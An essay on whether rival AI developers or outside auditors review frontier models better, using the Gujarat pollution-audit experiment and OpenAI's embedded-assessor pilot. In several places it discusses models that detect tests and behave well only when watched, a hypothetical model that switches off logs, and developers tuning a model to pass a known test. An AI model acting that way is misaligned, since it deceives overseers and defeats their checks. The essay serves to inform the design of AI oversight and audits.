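Like nuclear operators, AI developers are few and are partly exposed to one another's accidents. A disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict laws for all of them, but no law makes one developer pay for another's accident. Nuclear operators in the 1980s mostly sold electricity in separate regions at regulated prices, so they gained little when another company's plant closed. AI developers compete for the same customers, so they are less likely to be open with rivals about their mistakes.

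The accounting record suggests that this competition has one advantage, since rivals reviewed each other's work more critically. To keep that advantage, developers could copy the AICPA's ban on reciprocal reviews. With three or more companies, each could review the next, and the last could review the first. They would also have to stop a developer from changing reviewers after a bad result, perhaps by assigning reviewers at random.

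Developers could create some of the missing pressure themselves by setting up a mutual insurer that charges more after a bad review, or by having their chief executives go through the results together once a year. But they can't give anyone the power that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to close a plant, and no single American regulator yet has that kind of authority over frontier models. In the EU, the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, so a joint review there has stronger regulatory backing.

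## Evidence on whether outside auditors do better

In most of the older industry schemes, companies chose whether to join or who reviewed them. An experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat avoided this weakness by assigning auditors at random. It compared two ways of employing auditors and included no reviews by rivals, so it can't show whether outside auditors or rivals are better examiners. It does show how badly outside auditors can do when they depend on the company they examine.

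### Auditors who stopped working for the factory

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. For the plants in the experiment, a private auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

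But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. An auditor who did all the work would often have lost money, so some auditors probably made up their readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these incentives in 2009 and 2010. They put 233 of the 473 plants in the study, chosen at random, into a new system with four parts:

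1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. It ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of those plants without telling the auditors.

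Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, often just barely. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more accurately under the new one. This suggests that the old system led firms that could report honestly to misreport. Roughly three in ten plants in each group filed no audit, so the accuracy results cover only the plants that did.

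About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary.) The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as having a plant's electricity cut off, for plants far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the parts of the new system together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They think the parts depend on one another. Without checks, auditors paid a higher fee might just keep the extra money. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would have a reason to be lenient even with checks, because leniency would get them more work. And auditors assigned at random for too low a fee couldn't afford to take the measurements. Some evidence suggests that the accuracy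 bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise it separately.

Lawmakers therefore can't pick one part and expect the same result. Illinois, for example, still lets AI developers choose and pay their auditors.

A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives preliminary results from a test of whether more government inspections would also help. Doubling inspections from two to four a year led the regulator to cite more violations but didn't significantly reduce pollution. The report attributes this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty. The estimated reduction was 0.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for better audits. That difference could be due to chance, so it's weak evidence that improving audits reduces pollution more than adding inspections does.

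The design would need changes for AI. Two colleges using the same equipment should get similar readings from a chimney, but two evaluators can get very different results from the same model, as OpenAI and Anthropic found when they used unfamiliar tools. If evaluators earned more for agreeing with each other, an evaluator that found a fault the others had missed might earn less.

There are also far fewer AI developers than factories, so an evaluator would write fewer reports that could be rechecked. If each reading independently has a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked. An evaluator that writes one misleading report a year has only a 20% chance of having it rechecked. An AI scheme would therefore probably have to recheck part of every audit.

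### Four levels of assurance

Even an honest auditor can establish only what its access allows. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore grades audits by how much confidence they justify. Brundage and colleagues call these grades AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Access needed | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on the company's information | Some non-public information | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
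| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with less reliance on its statements | More non-public information, including about the organisation | The near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Enough to check more of the claims directly | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company hasn't deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Enough to detect deliberate deception | Not yet feasible |

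An auditor might need information on the model's internal workings, training processes and use of computing power, as well as management records and interviews with staff. In the invented dispute, an auditor at the first level could rerun the test and confirm the 6% result. An auditor at the second level could also check whether staff had seen this behaviour during training and ignored it. Only an auditor at the highest level could rule out that the developer had handed over a safer version of the model than the one it meant to sell. A joint review could do much of the first-level work but almost none of the work at the higher levels.

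When developers offered evaluators non-public information in early 2026, they usually negotiated a separate contract with each evaluator, and the public rarely saw the terms. The developer could influence the timing, the scope and what was published.

Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms to stop developers from choosing auditors for their leniency, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects financial auditors in the United States. It would do some of the checking that engineering colleges did in Gujarat. An audit's conclusions would expire when its main assumptions stopped being true, for example after a major change to the model.

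The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI later took on as embedded evaluators. Not every listed author endorses every claim. Much of the argument draws on other industries, and the paper doesn't measure whether audits make AI safer.

In some reported cases, government testers found problems that developers then fixed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers at CAISI, a US government body, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The testers first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws, and discovered the danger only after more analysis, so a shorter review might have missed it. But CAISI is a public body, and the account comes from the company it tested, so this isn't strong evidence about private auditors.

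### What the tests can measure

Outside auditors and rival developers both rely on an immature science of AI testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to know whether a result applies much beyond the exact setting of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results get less accurate as researchers move from testing a model to testing a whole system or a group of agents, because more things can vary. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested.

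These limits affect rivals more than embedded evaluators. A rival with API access can only run tests, while an embedded evaluator can also examine records of what a model did during training or when staff used it for real work. Those records may reveal a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Tests are still useful. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that today's models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of some goal beyond the task itself.

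There are too many of those records for people to read, so evaluators increasingly use AI models as judges. According to Kumari, Anthropic has warned that these judges can miss harmful information, prefer longer answers or favour models from their own developer. In one Anthropic benchmark, a model judging proposals for safety research agreed with experienced researchers only 60% of the time.

A rival developer can analyse the records with its own frontier model, which gives it an advantage over auditors that don't have one. In the Hugging Face investigation, the outside reviewers had to rely on an OpenAI model to study how OpenAI's agents behaved. A nonprofit could rent a model from another company, but only if the developer let confidential transcripts leave its systems.

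### Who the evaluators depend on

Developers have more leverage than any one evaluator. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who disclosed the Bing test in India, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

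METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has acknowledged that its access to unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it reasons to stay on good terms with developers. It also works from a research centre that hosts some of the developers' staff, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

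A central fund like the one in Gujarat would therefore solve only part of the problem. It could replace fees from a developer, but METR could still lose its access if it published something harsh. A legal right of access would help METR more, while a firm that depends on fees would need both the fund and the right of access.

The small number of qualified people makes random assignment harder too. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed with those of the people they assess. If ten organisations could assess a model's biological risks and six had ties to its developer, excluding those six would leave only four to choose from at random. Excluding everyone with a tie could leave no one who understands the model, so a scheme might have to accept some ties and publish them.

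### A pledge and three dismissals

Embedded evaluators could reduce the developer's control because they stay inside the company and don't need an invitation before each release. Anthropic took on evaluators from Accenture in September 2026 and from METR in October. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow. He promised "employee level" access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

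Ten days later, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. One was that a developer should have time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This protects users when a finding would help attackers, but it also gives the developer some control over when bad news appears.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own inquiry. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing.

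Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, and he denied doing so. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to disconnect it.

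Korbak also believed the real reason for the firing was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). This explanation differs from contact with METR, though the company could have objected to both.

OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said all three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a statement describing a more serious breach of trust than the researchers' letter suggested. METR declined to comment.

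Outsiders can't tell who is right, because neither side has published records that would settle the matter. A researcher could have meant well in helping an evaluator and still have broken a real rule. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees who don't know exactly what Korbak did wrong may decide to tell evaluators as little as possible. This fear would probably be stronger in a joint review, where the person asking questions works for a competitor.

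### The contracts OpenAI signed in November

OpenAI said in its October statement that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. On 16 November it announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has let outside teams test early versions of some models before release. The new assessors can also examine models during training and internal use.

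The table draws on the terms quoted by the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI approves which staff it may talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success) | A broader study of monitoring still needs an agreed scope |
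| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on site. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results influence decisions to release a model. METR can set its own priorities within the training run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the study is narrower than the one METR proposed.

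Goodfire's position is the least like an auditor's. It will help OpenAI debug its models, and OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that thezvi cites, but Goodfire turned the offer down. Its work may well make the models safer, but would be hard to present as an independent check.

Apollo has better publication rights than the Hugging Face reviewers had. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but cannot request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how these removals affect what readers can conclude. It can publish what it learned from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

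Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two weeks. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find the logs, Apollo can't publish the claim. It can still tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions. This tells readers less than publishing the claim would, but it stops OpenAI from hiding the matter completely.

Critics say the pilot falls well short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal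 Slack messages.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The pilot may therefore be a first step. But it isn't employee-level access in the ordinary sense, because employees can talk to colleagues without a company chaperone. An employee worried about the October dismissals would be especially unlikely to speak under these conditions.

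As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. Checking this is the central task of the audits Illinois will require. The pilot thus gives assessors deep access for some technical questions but leaves out much of the company-wide view that AAL-2 calls for. METR's arrangement at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2.

### Rivals and auditors compared

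| | Rival developer | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Builds similar models and has its own tests and computing power | May know several developers' practices, but has fewer staff and often borrows computing power |
| Access | Usually what customers get | Anything from customer access to nearly what employees get |
| Independence | May gain from a competitor's trouble, or trade leniency for leniency | Has no competing model, but may depend on the developer for fees or access |
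| Confidentiality | Could use what it learns in its own products | Could carry secrets between clients, though it has no model to improve |
| Power to compel | None | None, unless a law or contract provides it |

Rival developers' strongest advantage as reviewers is skill. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic argued after the 2025 exercise that no single research team could explore every useful way to test a model. Outside auditors have better access because they don't compete with the developer.

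Neither rival developers nor outside auditors are fully independent, but they are likely to make different mistakes. A rival that benefits from a developer's problems may report too many of them, while an auditor that the developer chooses and pays may report too few, as many pollution auditors did in Gujarat.

Suppose that 30 of 100 models have a serious fault. A rival flags 90% of the faulty models, but also 40% of the sound ones. An auditor flags 60% of the faulty models and only 5% of the sound ones.

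| Result | Chance that the model has a serious fault |
|---|---|
| The rival finds no problem | 7% |
| The auditor finds no problem | 15% |
| The rival raises an alarm | 49% |
| The auditor raises an alarm | 84% |

On these invented figures, a rival's approval is stronger evidence that a model is safe than an auditor's approval, but a warning is stronger evidence of a problem when it comes from the auditor. The rival's approval would lose its value if the two developers had agreed to go easy on each other. The auditor's approval would be more informative if someone other than the developer being audited chose and paid the auditor. How far real rivals and auditors differ in this way is unknown, because nobody has had both examine the same set of frontier models and compared the results.

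### Preparing an audit, or getting in its way

A joint review could help auditors decide where to look. In the example, the rival flags 55 of the 100 models. An auditor that examined only those would save almost half of its work and catch about 16 of the 30 faulty models, compared with 18 if it examined all 100. If the saved time let it catch 80% of the faulty models among those 55 instead of 60%, it would catch about 22. Narrowing the search this way could matter a good deal while qualified evaluators are scarce.

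For this to work, the reviewing developer would have to give the auditor its transcripts, test instructions and a list of the points still in dispute. In the invented case, the auditor could then skip the argument over the 6% figure and focus on the monitor the reviewed developer had offered. It could check company records to see whether that monitor had caught similar behaviour before, which the reviewing developer could not do.

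The auditor should still rerun some of the rival's tests. The colleges that checked readings in Gujarat were well suited to the job because they had the skill but never audited the same class of plant, so they weren't competing for the work. A rival developer has the skill to check an auditor's tests but also has an interest in the result. A second evaluator with no prospect of a contract from the reviewed developer would be a better choice to check them.

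A joint review could also use up time that an audit needs. If a model is available for review for 14 days before its release and a rival has it for the first ten, the auditor may get only four. Publication delays could also add up. A rival might agree to keep a fault private for 90 days while the developer repairs it, and an auditor that later confirmed the fault might grant another 90. Starting a single period on the day of the first report would avoid this.

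A reassuring joint review might also narrow the audit. The reviewed developer could argue that a competitor has already tested the model for deception, so the auditor should spend its limited time on something else. This would be reasonable if the competitor had seen the training records, but testing the model only through its API would leave most of the question unanswered.

The review may also make the tests less reliable for a later audit. Pollution auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters on the day of the visit. An AI developer that has seen a rival's tests can do something similar, perhaps without meaning to. After the dispute over the log, the developer might train its model on many versions of the same repair task until the model left the log alone in all 200 runs. An auditor that repeated the test would then find no failures, even if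 the model still switched off logs when moving files or installing software. The auditor therefore needs some tests that neither developer has seen.
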